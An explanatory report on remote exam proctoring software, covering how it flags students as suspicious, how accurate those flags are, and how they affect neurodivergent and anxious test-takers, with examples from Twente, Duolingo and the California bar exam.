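# Remote exam proctoring and its effects on neurodivergent and anxious students

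## What is remote proctoring, and who is meant by neurodivergent and anxious students?

Remote proctoring, usually called remote invigilation in Britain, is the monitoring of students who take an exam outside an exam hall, most often at home. A webcam and microphone record the student, software records or locks the computer screen, and a person or a program looks for signs of cheating. Universities use it, as do the bodies that run admissions tests and professional exams. It became widespread in 2020, when COVID-19 closed campuses, and students and researchers have objected to it ever since. Many objections concern two overlapping groups: neurodivergent students, whose minds work differently from most people's, as in autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and students who become anxious in exams.

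### One exam session

Respondus Monitor is one of the most common proctoring products in North American universities. *Student Perspective of Monitor Process*, a help page from the university DMU, lists up to eight steps before the first question appears. The student agrees to the terms of use, confirms that the webcam works and records a five-second test video. After reading the instructor's notes and five screens of tips, the student photographs their face and their photo ID. The student then does a room scan, which Respondus calls an environment check, by turning the computer around to film the room and show that it contains no notes, books or extra devices. The exam opens only after the software detects the student's face. If the software loses the face during the exam, a message may appear on the screen. A student who closes the browser early has to type in a reason for the instructor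 to read.

Not every exam uses all eight steps. Instructors can turn off the room scan, and University of Nevada, Reno's *Setting up a quiz using Respondus Monitor* recommends doing so because the scan raises privacy concerns and makes the quiz take longer to start.

After the exam, the instructor opens a class list that shows a "Review Priority" of low, medium or high for each student, according to Respondus's site. This is in effect a suspicion score. The instructor can also see the video and a timeline with flags marked in red. A flag is how the software or a human proctor marks a session, or a moment in it, as possible cheating. Respondus Monitor raises one when the student's face leaves the frame, when a second face appears, or when the student tries to switch to another application. It also raises flags for a dropped internet connection, bad lighting and a badly angled camera, which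 have little to do with cheating. The University of Houston's *How to Review Test Videos with Respondus Monitor* warns staff that tests of under a minute often come out as high priority, and that low light or people walking behind the student can also trigger the flag for poor face detection.

Respondus says that "Flags aren't cheating" and that the instructor has to judge. Virginia Community College System's *Respondus Monitor* describes the product as a deterrent and lets each instructor decide how much of the video to review.

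### Live, recorded and automated proctoring

Researchers usually sort remote proctoring into three types. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) defines them by who watches the student and when. In live proctoring, a person watches the student in real time. In recorded proctoring, a person reviews the video and computer logs after the exam. In automated proctoring, software flags suspicious events for a person to review, as in the session above.

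Products combine these methods. The University of South Alabama has offered instructors a live service for high-stakes exams and a cheaper one for low- and middle-stakes exams. In the cheaper service, a person starts the session, the system records it, and a professional reviews the recording. Students pay for both services. For students, the main difference between live and automated proctoring is timing. A live proctor can interrupt them in the middle of a question, but under automated proctoring they may not learn of a flag until days later, if at all.

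### How its use spread

Remote proctoring existed well before the pandemic. *Proctor Systems*, by LisTedTECH, a firm that tracks education technology, identifies waves of adoption in 2014 and 2017, as North American colleges built up online courses. In March 2020, there were almost as many new installations as in the whole previous year, according to LisTedTECH's *Proctoring Software*. On 7 April 2020, EDUCAUSE (2020), an association for technology in higher education, polled 312 institutions, most of them in the United States, and found that 54% were using remote proctoring and another 23% were planning or considering it.

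That figure is an imprecise measure of remote proctoring because EDUCAUSE counted lockdown browsers, which block other programs during an exam but don't necessarily use a camera. For a larger count, EDUCAUSE's *Proctoring Software in Higher Ed* (2021), two researchers searched the websites of 2,155 US and Canadian colleges in November 2020 and found that 62.9% mentioned at least one of five leading proctoring services. A mention shows that somebody on campus uses the service, but not how many exams or students it covers.

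Remote proctoring remained in use after campuses reopened. EdSurge's *Automated Proctoring Swept In During Pandemic* (2021) reported that sales were still strong in late 2021, and people kept taking proctored exams for reasons other than lockdown. In *Re-Examining the Examiners*, Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 Americans in 2024 who had taken a remotely proctored exam. These respondents were more comfortable with most forms of monitoring than respondents to a similar survey in 2020, and 53% preferred online exams to traditional ones. They were older than the 2020 group, most of whom were under 25, and only about a fifth were current students, though the researchers found no difference between students and non-students in attitudes to privacy. Even if most people are at ease with the camera, a minority may find it very hard, and this kind of survey was not designed to find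 them.

### Where things stand in late 2026

On 15 October 2026 UWorld (2026), a test-preparation company, added Respondus Monitor to the learning platform it sells to nursing schools. In July the University of Alaska Anchorage announced that it would close its main testing centre, citing falling demand and a lack of money. Students there will instead use systems such as Honorlock, an automated proctoring product, or sit exams in person with their professors. The Northern Light's *UAA permanently shuts down testing center* reported that the centre's staff dispute the claim about demand. The separate testing centre for disabled students will stay open.

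Two large testing bodies have moved back towards test centres. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) runs the LSAT, the main entrance test for US law schools. It introduced remote testing during the pandemic, and from August 2023 test-takers could choose between home and a test centre, according to WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026). In August 2025, 39% of 26,559 test-takers chose remote testing, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. In February 2026 LSAC's executive vice president, Krinsky, announced in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that almost everyone would have to go to a test centre from the August 2026 test onwards, mainly for security reasons. She added that remote test-takers, though only about 40% of the total, accounted for most of the scores LSAC held back for checking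 and most of the people whom technical or proctoring problems kept from finishing.

According to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) limits remote testing to people who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre and people with medical needs that a centre cannot meet. All of them get a live human proctor and heightened security. In LSAC's July podcast *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), its head of LSAT operations gave the example of a candidate who needs a human reader, since two people talking would disturb the rest of the room. LSAC decides whether an approved accommodation means testing at home. She also said that 99.7% of US test-takers in November 2025 lived within three hours of a centre. Disabled candidates may therefore be heavily over-represented in the small group that still tests remotely.

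ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, made a similar decision with a different exception. According to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, ACCA stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exam sessions into centres from March 2026. Remote exams continue only in countries without a centre, except for one sustainability diploma that stays remote everywhere. Students with disabilities get their adjustments inside the centre. ACCA's stated reason is the security of remote exams "as technology evolves". Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports chief executive Helen Brand's view that online safeguards can no longer keep up with cheating, particularly with AI.

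AI also pushes universities towards supervised exams of some kind, because it can credibly do nearly all of undergraduates' take-home work, according to an MIT committee's August 2026 conclusion (reported in Constantin, 2026, *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*).

### Neurodivergent and anxious students

"Neurodivergent" is a broad everyday word, not a diagnosis. It covers autism, ADHD, dyslexia and Tourette syndrome, among other conditions, and some people extend it to mental health conditions. Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that affects how a person communicates and relates to others. It usually comes with a strong need for routine, intense interests, or unusual sensitivity to things like sound and light. People with ADHD have lasting difficulty steering their attention, sitting still or holding back impulses, and this interferes with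 their daily life. Many autistic people and many people with ADHD stim, meaning they rock, flap their hands, tap or hum to help regulate their attention or feelings. Kwapisz and colleagues list stimming, fidgeting and going to the toilet among the behaviours that have brought false suspicion on disabled students in proctored exams.

Test anxiety is worry and physical arousal, such as a racing heart or a dry mouth, brought on by being tested. It ranges from ordinary nerves to panic that stops a student from thinking. It is not a diagnosis in its own right, and many students who have it have never seen a doctor about it.

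These groups overlap heavily. Many autistic people also have ADHD, and anxiety disorders are more common in both groups than in the general population. Some people in each group are also very sensitive to rejection or criticism. Kwapisz and colleagues' interviews with sixteen US students, all of whom had approved exam adjustments, show how hard it is to separate these groups. Thirteen of the students were asked how exams in general made them feel, before the interviews turned to the camera. Nine named anxiety and three named stress. Psychological conditions such as anxiety disorders were the most common type of disability in the sample. Because of its small size and the way it was recruited, the sample cannot give a rate for students in general.

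An accommodation is an approved change to exam conditions for a disabled student, such as extra time, breaks, a separate room or a human reader. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires testing bodies to provide accommodations to people who can document an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, so that their results reflect what they know. Many students who use accommodations have conditions that nobody can see, and Kwapisz and colleagues note that these students may not call themselves disabled or tell anyone about their condition. Some advocates of neurodiversity regard certain cognitive differences as human variety rather than impairments. As a result, studies that recruit through a disability office miss every student who never applied for help, and surveys that use the question "Are you disabled?" also miss some students who did apply.

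### Counting flags

A false flag is a flag on a student who did not cheat. Two rates describe how well a system performs. Sensitivity is the share of cheating students that the system flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of honest students that it flags.

Even when proctoring software has a low false-flag rate, most of the students it flags may be honest. Suppose 10 of 200 students cheat on an exam. The software flags 8 of the 10 cheaters, a sensitivity of 80%, and 19 of the 190 honest students, a false-flag rate of 10%. Of the 27 flagged students, 19 (about 70%) did not cheat.

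Vendors use some of these words differently. In Respondus Monitor, "sensitivity" is a setting (strict, standard or relaxed) that controls how much the software reacts to, for example, a partly hidden face. Respondus also uses "false positive" for narrower errors, such as marking a student as missing when their face is plainly visible. A student who rocks out of the frame is missing from it for a moment, so the flag is correct by Respondus's definition, but it is still a false flag if the student was not cheating.

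### Three separate claims

Critics of remote proctoring often combine three claims that need separate evidence: that the software misjudges neurodivergent and anxious students, that being watched distresses them, and that this lowers their results. To show misjudgement, researchers have to compare how often the software flags honest students in different groups, which requires knowing who was honest. They can study distress through interviews, questionnaires and measures of the body's stress response, and it could be severe even if the software never made a mistake. Lower results are the hardest to establish, because marks may also fall under proctoring when fewer people cheat, and a drop in the class average doesn't by itself show whether distress or reduced cheating caused it.

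## How does the software decide that a student looks suspicious?

Automated proctoring software records the student and the computer, runs detectors over the recording, compares some of the results with those of other students, and combines them into a suspicion score, which may be a number or a grade. A person then decides whether anything needs following up. Vendors publish only part of how this works, and much of what outsiders know comes from the instructions that universities write for their staff and from an experiment with 30 students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes how Proctorio, a widely used automated product, was configured for that experiment and how it scored each student.

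### What the software records

According to HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht's *F.A.Q*, when a student sits an exam at home, Proctorio collects video and sound of the student and the room, screen activity, keystrokes, head and eye movements, the web pages visited, the network address and the answers. Not every exam collects all of this. In its guide for exam administrators, Proctorio (2021) treats video, audio, screen recording, web traffic and room scans as separate options. A university can also prohibit some of them. At the University of Pittsburgh, the provost's guidelines prohibit audio recording, according to the university's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)*.

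Respondus Monitor uses data from the webcam video, the computer and its network connection, and the student's activity in the exam, such as when they start and when they save each answer.

Detectors turn this material into events or measurements. The simplest ones follow fixed rules and record when a student pastes text, resizes the browser window or tries to switch to another application. These records are almost certainly accurate, though the student's reason may be innocent. Sound is harder to interpret. Proctorio measures audio level, and a check before the exam is supposed to separate the room's background noise from talking. A student who hums or reads questions under their breath can raise the level just as a conversation would. Some students in the Twente experiment received many sound flags because of noise outside.

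### Faces, identities and gaze

Three techniques analyse the video. Face detection counts the faces in an image and flags a missing student or a second person.

Face recognition compares two faces to decide whether they belong to the same person. Proctorio's administrator guide describes comparing a photo ID with pictures of the test-taker, and Respondus Monitor has a flag for a different person appearing during the exam. A recognition error could wrongly suggest that somebody else took the exam, whereas a detection error suggests that the student left.

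Respondus says face detection works less well when the student turns away from the camera, has a hand on their face, or is partly out of the frame. Baseball caps, reflective glasses and a bright window behind the student also cause trouble. Several of these behaviors are common under stress. An anxious student may hold their head in their hands, and a student who rocks may keep moving partly out of the picture. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) found that Respondus Monitor flagged students with darker skin more often.

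Gaze estimation uses the position of a student's head and eyes to estimate where they are looking, usually as a direction. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes Duolingo's system for its English test, which people take at home. A model predicts a gaze direction for each video frame and plots it as a dot. A proctor who notices the test-taker looking away can select the dots around that direction, and the software highlights every other moment when the test-taker looked the same way.

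The plot does not show whether the person was looking at the screen. To work that out, the software would need to know the relative positions of the screen, camera and person, which takes calibration. Shih and colleagues expected the model to perform poorly without a human, and they warn against using the plot alone to decide that somebody looked away. They also note that people naturally look at arbitrary spots while thinking, and that proctors judge this behaviour less consistently than something like plagiarism.

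Even with calibration, a laptop webcam gives only a rough estimate of where someone is looking. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested a webcam eye tracker called Chiasm on 505 people using their own computers. Each person first followed dots on the screen to calibrate the software. The average error was 2.39 cm immediately afterwards, 3.18 cm on the next set of dots, and 3.77 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. In a separate group of 101 people, WebGazer, a popular free tracker, was off by 4.51 cm at first and 6.18 cm by the end. A typical laptop screen is about 30 cm wide and less than 20 cm high.

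Belopolsky and Perdreau co-founded the company that makes Chiasm, so their comparison with WebGazer deserves some caution, but they had no reason to exaggerate their own tracker's errors. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026), a study unconnected with Chiasm, found something similar. The median error with participants' own webcams and WebGazer was 3.72 degrees (about 4 cm at a viewing distance of 60 cm), compared with 0.76 degrees in the laboratory.

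Much of the error in webcam eye tracking comes from the webcam. Laboratory eye trackers light the eye with infrared, measure the reflection and take 500 to 2,000 readings a second. Webcams have no infrared light and usually take 30 to 60 pictures a second, in which each eye may cover only a few pixels. They also change their exposure automatically, and students at home don't use chin rests. Glasses increase the error. In Belopolsky and Perdreau's last round, the 42 people who wore them had an average error of 4.95 cm, compared with 3.73 cm for everyone else.

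With errors of this size, software can probably tell a student facing the screen from one facing the door. It will have trouble telling a student looking at the bottom of the screen from one looking at the desk just below it, where there may be scratch paper that the exam allows. Some honest students at Twente were flagged for looking away because they were restless or working out an answer on paper.

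### From events to a score

Proctorio's scheme, as Bergmans and colleagues describe it, has two parts. The first is a set of metrics, each with a weight that the instructor can change. They cover navigating away from the exam, keystrokes, copying and pasting, resizing the browser, audio level, head and eye movement, multiple faces, and leaving the room. In the default profile the researchers used, keystrokes had a weight of 0 and the other seven had a weight of 1.

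The other part is a list of abnormalities, which the instructor can only turn on or off. An abnormality flags students who differ from the group average, for example in how much they click or scroll, how loud their surroundings are, or how long they take. There is also one for what Proctorio calls exam collusion, which flags students who took the exam at the same time on the same network, according to Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021). It could easily flag two housemates on the same course.

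Proctorio combines weighted metrics and the number of abnormalities into a "suspicion level" from 0 to 100. By default, 0 to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high, but instructors can change these ranges.

University guides disagree about how much of the score depends on other students. Temple University says that the software calculates metrics for each image and compares students with the class only for abnormalities. Cal State Fullerton's *Proctorio Gradebook Overview* says that both metrics and abnormalities involve comparison with the class. It adds that abnormalities require more than three exam attempts and are best reviewed after everyone has finished. Oregon State University suggests that comparing students' surroundings may be useful in large classes, where there are enough people to show a statistical difference.

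Comparing students with a class average can cause problems, especially for disabled students. All three profiles in the Twente experiment had the abnormality for exam duration turned on, and a student who uses approved extra time could take much longer than the class average. Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ*, updated in September 2026, warns instructors that permitted behaviour and assistive technology may produce flags, and asks them to take approved accommodations into account. Proctorio says its settings can be changed for an individual or a group, but somebody has to know the student needs the change and make it.

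Respondus Monitor grades a student's Review Priority as low, medium or high instead of giving a number. Respondus says that the grade comes from the flagged events, with "weights and other adjustments" that it doesn't specify. DMU's *Respondus Monitor Post Exam Review* says more simply that it depends on the number of flags. McMaster University's *How do I interpret the Respondus LockDown Browser priority report?* says that it measures both the quality of the recording and possible violations of the rules. A poor recording alone can therefore raise a student's priority. In the 2022 study of skin tone, which covered four large courses at one US university, 82% of students had low priority, 5% medium and 13% high.

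Instructors can change the scores in both Proctorio and Respondus after the exam. Taft College's *Reviewing Exams with Proctorio* (2020) says that moving from the lenient to the moderate setting will raise students' suspicion levels. Respondus advertises that when an instructor changes the sensitivity setting on the results page, the priority scores and the ranking of students update immediately.

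### A worked example

Proctorio doesn't publish its formula. EDPS's *TechSonar 2025-2026* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, includes transparency among the challenges that automated proctoring raises. An invented formula can still show what weights do. Suppose that each metric has a score from 0 to 100 and that the session score is their weighted average:

session score = sum of (weight × metric score) ÷ sum of weights

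An honest student who rocks in their chair and whispers the questions to themselves might score 90 on head and eye movement, 90 on sound and 10 on each of the other five metrics. If all seven metrics have a weight of 1, the session score is (90 + 90 + 50) ÷ 7, or about 33, which is low under Proctorio's default boundaries.

The instructor then raises the weight of sound to 3, as the Twente researchers did in a profile they called "audio". The weights now add up to 9, and the score is (90 + 270 + 50) ÷ 9, or about 46, which moves the student from low to medium even though their behavior hasn't changed.

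The real formula clearly differs from a simple weighted average, which would lower a quiet student's score when sound counted for more. In the Twente experiment, the suspicion level rose in all 40 recorded exam attempts under the audio profile, which gave sound more weight and also turned on an abnormality for sound. The same recording of one honest student received a level of 21 under the default profile and 41 under both of the researchers' stricter profiles, the second of which gave more weight to keystrokes and to copying and pasting.

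"Suspicious" largely means unlike the rest of the class under settings that an instructor chose. Rocking may stand out in a class where nobody else rocks, and a noisy flat may stand out if most students live somewhere quiet. Oregon State University advises instructors to reduce the weight of audio if the software almost always flags background noise from students' homes. This is sensible advice, but it helps only when many students have the same problem, because an instructor has much less reason to adjust the settings for one student.

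Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide* argues that the company's software follows the rules set by the institution and makes no judgments. It also says the suspicion level is zero by default, so nobody gets a flag unless an administrator changes the setting. This doesn't match the default profile in the Twente experiment, where seven metrics counted from the start. Perhaps the default has changed since the experiment, or the university's own installation differed. Either way, instructors control only part of the judgment. The Twente profiles let them choose how much head movement counts towards the score, but have no setting for how far a head must move before it looks suspicious.

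### The person who reviews the flags

Vendors and universities agree that a person has to decide whether a student cheated. At HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht, which has one of the more careful procedures, a staff member looks at the moments the software marked and dismisses harmless ones, such as a sip of water. If something seems odd, the exam board watches the footage too, so at least two people assess any suspicion of fraud.

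The score still affects how closely a reviewer looks. At Twente, staff watched the whole video if the score was above 30 under the default profile. Between 21 and 30, they looked at the peaks Proctorio had marked, and at 20 or below they only made a spot check. They found full recordings so boring that everyone ended up clicking through the highlights. Bergmans and colleagues also mention that the technical university in Eindhoven recommended always reviewing the 20% of students with the highest scores. Under this rule, staff review a fifth of every class even if nobody cheated and all the scores are low.

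Some companies instead have a person respond to alerts during the exam. Honorlock's *The AI-Only Trap* describes a service that sends AI alerts to a live proctor, who can check what is happening and enter the session. To sell the service, Honorlock argues that software alone flags coughing and adjusting in a chair, and that instructors don't have time to review all the alerts. A live check could clear up a false flag within a minute, but a stranger might also interrupt a student whose fidgeting set off the alert.

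### What newer products add

Typing analysis is the best documented of the recent additions. Duolingo uses it to detect copy-typing, or typing out text from another source instead of composing it. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The software records when the test-taker presses and releases each key, then calculates how long they hold each key, the gaps between keys, and the number and length of pauses. It replaces the letters with broad categories such as typing, deleting and moving the cursor, so the model analyzes the rhythm of the writing but not the words.

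The researchers trained and tested a neural network on about 12,000 answers from sessions where proctors had confirmed outside help and 126,000 from sessions with no violations. The network uses both short bursts of typing and patterns across the whole answer. Models that used the sequence of keystrokes generally did better than those that used only averages and totals. But the labels came from proctors' decisions, so the network learned to recognise what proctors had judged to be cheating, including any mistakes they made.

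Duolingo also tested whether its proctors could catch the software's errors. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) estimate that the typing model has a false-flag rate of about 1% at the threshold they used. They attached fake copy-typing alerts to 170 sessions that had already passed review and mixed them into the proctors' normal work without telling the proctors. The proctors rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second test with 170 more sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts. Rejections of genuine alerts also rose, from 9% to 13%, and nobody knows how many of those rejections were correct.

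Nationality also made a difference. In the first test, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts for American, Canadian and French test-takers but only 18% for Chinese test-takers. The groups had 25 and 28 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap was statistically significant.

Both versions of the instructions told proctors to look for "unusual body movements" and "irregular eye movements" as signs of copy-typing. If the software wrongly flagged a neurodivergent student's typing, a proctor could take their stimming or looking away to think as confirmation. Belzak and colleagues did not test this, but a human check can repeat the software's mistake if both treat the same behaviour as suspicious.

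Proctoring companies have also begun to sell agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Talview's *Alvy AI Proctoring Agent*, Alvy alerts staff to possible infractions and helps test-takers during the exam. Talview says that the latest version answers candidates directly, so they don't have to wait for a human. The company has a US patent on the agent, which e-Assessment Association's *Talview Secures Patent for Alvy* describes as "perceiving, deciding, and acting" and 95% accurate at detecting deepfakes and AI. That figure doesn't show how often Alvy wrongly flags students. Talview's marketing also claims that human oversight can increase stress and that Alvy provides a relaxed exam, but the students most affected by stress might find any monitoring difficult.

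Other additions monitor more of the student's computer. Temple University's *Advanced Security Proctorio Settings* (2026), a draft guide, describes new features that detect programs, virtual machines and hardware, introduced for autumn 2026 to block AI cheating tools. Students have to install a separate application as well as the browser extension. Because of accessibility restrictions, the guide advises staff not to disable the clipboard, printing or right-clicking.

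*Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) uses students' activity on the course website in the first eight weeks of the semester to predict their risk of cheating with AI in the final exam. It builds on an earlier study of text selection, right-clicking and switching away from the exam window, which found patterns that could be associated with AI-assisted cheating in about a third of students. The earlier study used clustering, which groups people by similarity without needing to know who actually cheated. The newer study's predictions are meant to help teachers offer support before the exam.

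In a thesis on a prototype proctoring system, Wegiriya instead proposes learning each student's usual behaviour from mock exams and combining this with fixed rules. A student who always rocks would then be compared with their own usual rocking rather than with a classmate who sits still. This could help students who stim if they behave the same way in mock and real exams, but an anxious student may be much calmer in a mock exam because the result doesn't count.

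## How often are the flags right?

Nobody knows for certain who cheated in a real exam, so researchers measure the accuracy of flags either by staging an exam and telling some people to cheat, or by comparing the flags with human reviewers' decisions. Few researchers have done either, and according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), there is little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring detects cheating.

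### The staged exam at Twente

For the Twente experiment, Bergmans and colleagues recruited 30 paid volunteers from the university's 720 computer science undergraduates. The volunteers sat a test modelled on a first-year exam they had already taken, and their results did not count. The researchers told 6 to cheat in any way they could think of, told 5 to act nervous by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual, and asked the other 19 to behave as they would in a real exam.

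The cheaters knew who the other cheaters were and could plan together. The researchers asked them to focus on technical methods, because Proctorio had rarely detected simple ones such as cheat sheets in an earlier informal test. Several used a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one, to look things up. Others got help over a voice call. One used paper notes and sent a friend a photo from his phone.

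Under its default settings, Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters, meaning that none had a suspicion level of 60 or more. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, one reviewer per recording, without knowing each student's role. They caught one cheater, a student whom Proctorio had locked out several times as she tried to switch screens. The researchers, who knew who the cheaters were, also tried to design settings that would expose each one. For three of the six, no combination of settings put the student among the 20% with the highest scores.

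Proctorio flagged none of the 24 honest students, including the 5 who were acting nervous. The human reviewers wrongly suspected one of the 24, a false-flag rate of about 4%. According to the published table of results, that student was one of the five acting nervous. The reviewers also labelled six students as nervous, all of whom had been behaving normally. So staff who watch a recording may be poor judges of why a student is fidgeting.

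The software's lack of false accusations also depends on the settings. Under the default profile, it flagged nobody, though six honest students, two of them from the nervous group, and three cheaters had medium scores. Honest students had the two highest scores, 51 and 49. Under at least one of the two stricter profiles, four honest students had a high score. Settings strict enough to catch some of the cheaters would have flagged honest students too.

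### How little 30 students can prove

With only six cheaters in the Twente test, catching none is compatible with a wide range of true detection rates. If the software really caught 46% of cheaters like these, it would still miss all six about once in 40 experiments (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025). That probability is the conventional cut-off for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the result rules out a detection rate much above 46% but not one of 40%.

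The same calculation gives an upper limit on the false-flag rate of 14% for all 24 honest students and 52% for the five who acted nervous. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the software flags half of all visibly nervous students.

Acting nervous also differs from stimming because an actor can choose when to mutter and can stop if it gets in the way of a question. A student who rocks to stay focused may do it for the whole exam, and a student with tics can't simply stop. Nothing was at stake in the test, so Bergmans and colleagues thought the cheaters might have been calmer and harder to catch than in a real exam. A study of this size that uses actors can't give a false-flag rate for neurodivergent students.

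Proctorio spokesperson David Lux responded to the findings by referring Motherboard, Vice's technology site, to three other studies that covered more subjects and had larger samples. Motherboard pointed out that none was a controlled experiment. They used surveys or statistical models to estimate how many students cheat and what students think of proctoring, so they could not show whether the software catches anyone. The Cheat Sheet's *Interview with an Essay Mill Founder*, an issue of a newsletter about academic cheating, objected that people were wrongly presenting the experiment as proof that proctoring doesn't catch cheating. Six computer science students who plan together are unusually hard to catch, but the earlier trial with cheat sheets suggests that less skilled students could get away with it too, and a laptop camera doesn't show what a student does below chest height.

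### Comparing software with human proctors

Tweissi, Al Etaiwi and Al Eisawi (2022), in *The Accuracy of AI-Based Automatic Proctoring in Online Exams*, studied real students on a larger scale. At a university in the Middle East, 244 students took online exams in 14 courses under an automated system. Five human proctors then checked its results on five measures: screen violations, speech, a different face, more than one face, and eye movement. The researchers averaged the measures into one decision per attempt and compared the software's decisions with the proctors'. They judged the software wrong in 74 of the 244 attempts, or 30%.

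This figure is not a false-flag rate. The researchers didn't know who had cheated and treated the human proctors as correct, although the Twente reviewers missed five of six cheaters. An incorrect decision could also be a violation that the software missed. The software seems to have erred mostly by flagging too much, since its violation score averaged 35.61%, compared with 25.95% for the humans.

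Laboratory results look better. *The three-eyed invigilator* describes a rotating camera system in which some combinations of models detected 90% of cheating when students acted out six scripted scenarios. But developers can build a system around scenarios they know in advance, and a high detection rate doesn't show how often the system would flag an honest student who looks away to think.

Testing companies have more data, but they also use human decisions as their standard. Shih and colleagues had 11 Duolingo proctors try the company's gaze tool on 300 test sessions, and the proctors' opinions of it were positive. As a next step, the researchers planned to compare the accuracy of proctors alone, software alone and the two together. Because they had no independent record of who had looked away, they proposed to use the majority opinion of several proctors as the correct answer.

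The clearest published false-flag rate is the 1% that Duolingo estimates for its copy-typing detector. Duolingo requires a human proctor to review each alert before anyone acts on it. But if proctors upheld false alerts as often as they upheld the fake alerts in the company's experiments, 3 to 5 of every 1,000 honest test-takers would still have a flag upheld.

The true number could be higher because Belzak and colleagues left borderline and complicated sessions out of the experiments and mostly used sessions that the detector had rated very unlikely to involve copy-typing. False alerts in real exams are more likely to come from sessions where something did look odd, and proctors may find those alerts harder to dismiss.

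### Why most flagged students can be honest

Most of the flagged students were honest in the earlier example of 200 students, and the same can happen with a false-flag rate half as high. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 100 of 2,000 students cheat, and the software has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-flag rate of 5%. It flags 50 of the cheaters and 95 of the 1,900 honest students. Of the 145 flagged students, 95 (66%) did nothing wrong.

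In general, if c is the share of students who cheat, s the sensitivity and f the false-flag rate, then

share of flagged students who are honest = f(1 − c) ÷ [f(1 − c) + sc]

The result depends heavily on c, the share of students who cheat. If 600 of the 2,000 students cheat, the software flags 300 cheaters and 70 honest students, so only 19% of the flagged students are honest. An instructor who believes cheating is common will therefore trust a flag much more than one who believes it is rare, even if both use the same software.

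Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of students who cheat in any one exam. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. Surveys like these probably understate how many students have ever cheated, but the share who cheat in a given exam could still be much lower. The paper also cites a study of about 2,000 students in 18 courses, whose unproctored online scores correlated with their supervised in-person results at 0.59 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The researchers concluded that cheating was either not widespread or did little to raise scores.

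When cheating is rare, lowering the false-flag rate makes flags far more trustworthy. If 100 of the 2,000 students cheat and the software flags 50 of them either way, cutting the rate from 5% to 1% reduces the number of honest students flagged from 95 to 19. Vendors could lower the rate by flagging fewer people, though they would probably miss more cheaters.

### What happened in the California bar exam

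Few of the flags raised in California's October 2020 bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, led to upheld violations. The exam was completed online by 8,920 people. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reported that 3,190 of them (36%) had their tests flagged for review. The State Bar sent 432 violation notices, and by 8 January 2021 it had upheld 47, with another six pending.

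The 47 cases were about 1.5% of those flagged, the State Bar told Bloomberg Tax (*California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test*, 2021). Not all 47 people had cheated. Some had left the camera's view, or had an electronic device or food and drink in the room.

If the 47 were the only rule-breakers, the false-flag rate was 35%. It was probably somewhat lower, because reviewers upheld a notice only if there was "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, and some people whose cases the State Bar dropped may have cheated without leaving such evidence on video. But it would take hundreds of missed cases to lower the rate much.

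Other states had very different results. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote test-takers and had closed nine cases with no further action. Texas had 1,116 test-takers and sent fewer than 20 notices. ExamSoft, which supplied the software for the October exam, gave its clients the basic parameters for flagging but left each state to decide what counted as a violation. An honest candidate's chance of receiving a letter therefore depended largely on which state's exam they took.

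Even a notice that the State Bar later dropped could frighten candidates. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of them, told the ABA Journal that California had caused unnecessary panic by sending the notices before any human had looked at the files. The State Bar's spokesperson described an initial staff review of the flagged videos. The reasons given in the notices included eyes that were sometimes out of the webcam's view and audio that did not work.

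### Who reviews the flags?

Human review can remove false flags, but only if reviewers watch the recording and judge it independently. At Twente, one of the cheaters used a virtual machine and had a suspicion level of 13, low enough for the recording to get only a spot check. Reviewers who follow the software's highlights are unlikely to find cheating that the software missed, and they see honest students mainly at the moments when they looked odd.

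Reviewers also disagree with one another, especially about looking away. Duolingo found that its proctors' decisions varied about as much as those of emergency nurses judging how ill a patient is. By one measure, disagreement over looking away fell by more than half as the company retrained outlying proctors and monitored their decisions. Belzak's *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* also found that proctors may be more likely to report test-takers whose nationality differs from their own.

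At many universities, the bigger problem is that alerts go unreviewed. *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020) describes an audit of the University of Iowa's use of Proctorio in online courses in autumn 2019. It reports that 73% of instructors had turned down a central department's offer to review alerts for them. Only 14% of the alerts in their courses were reviewed, compared with more than 90% where the department did the work. The university then made departmental review the default.

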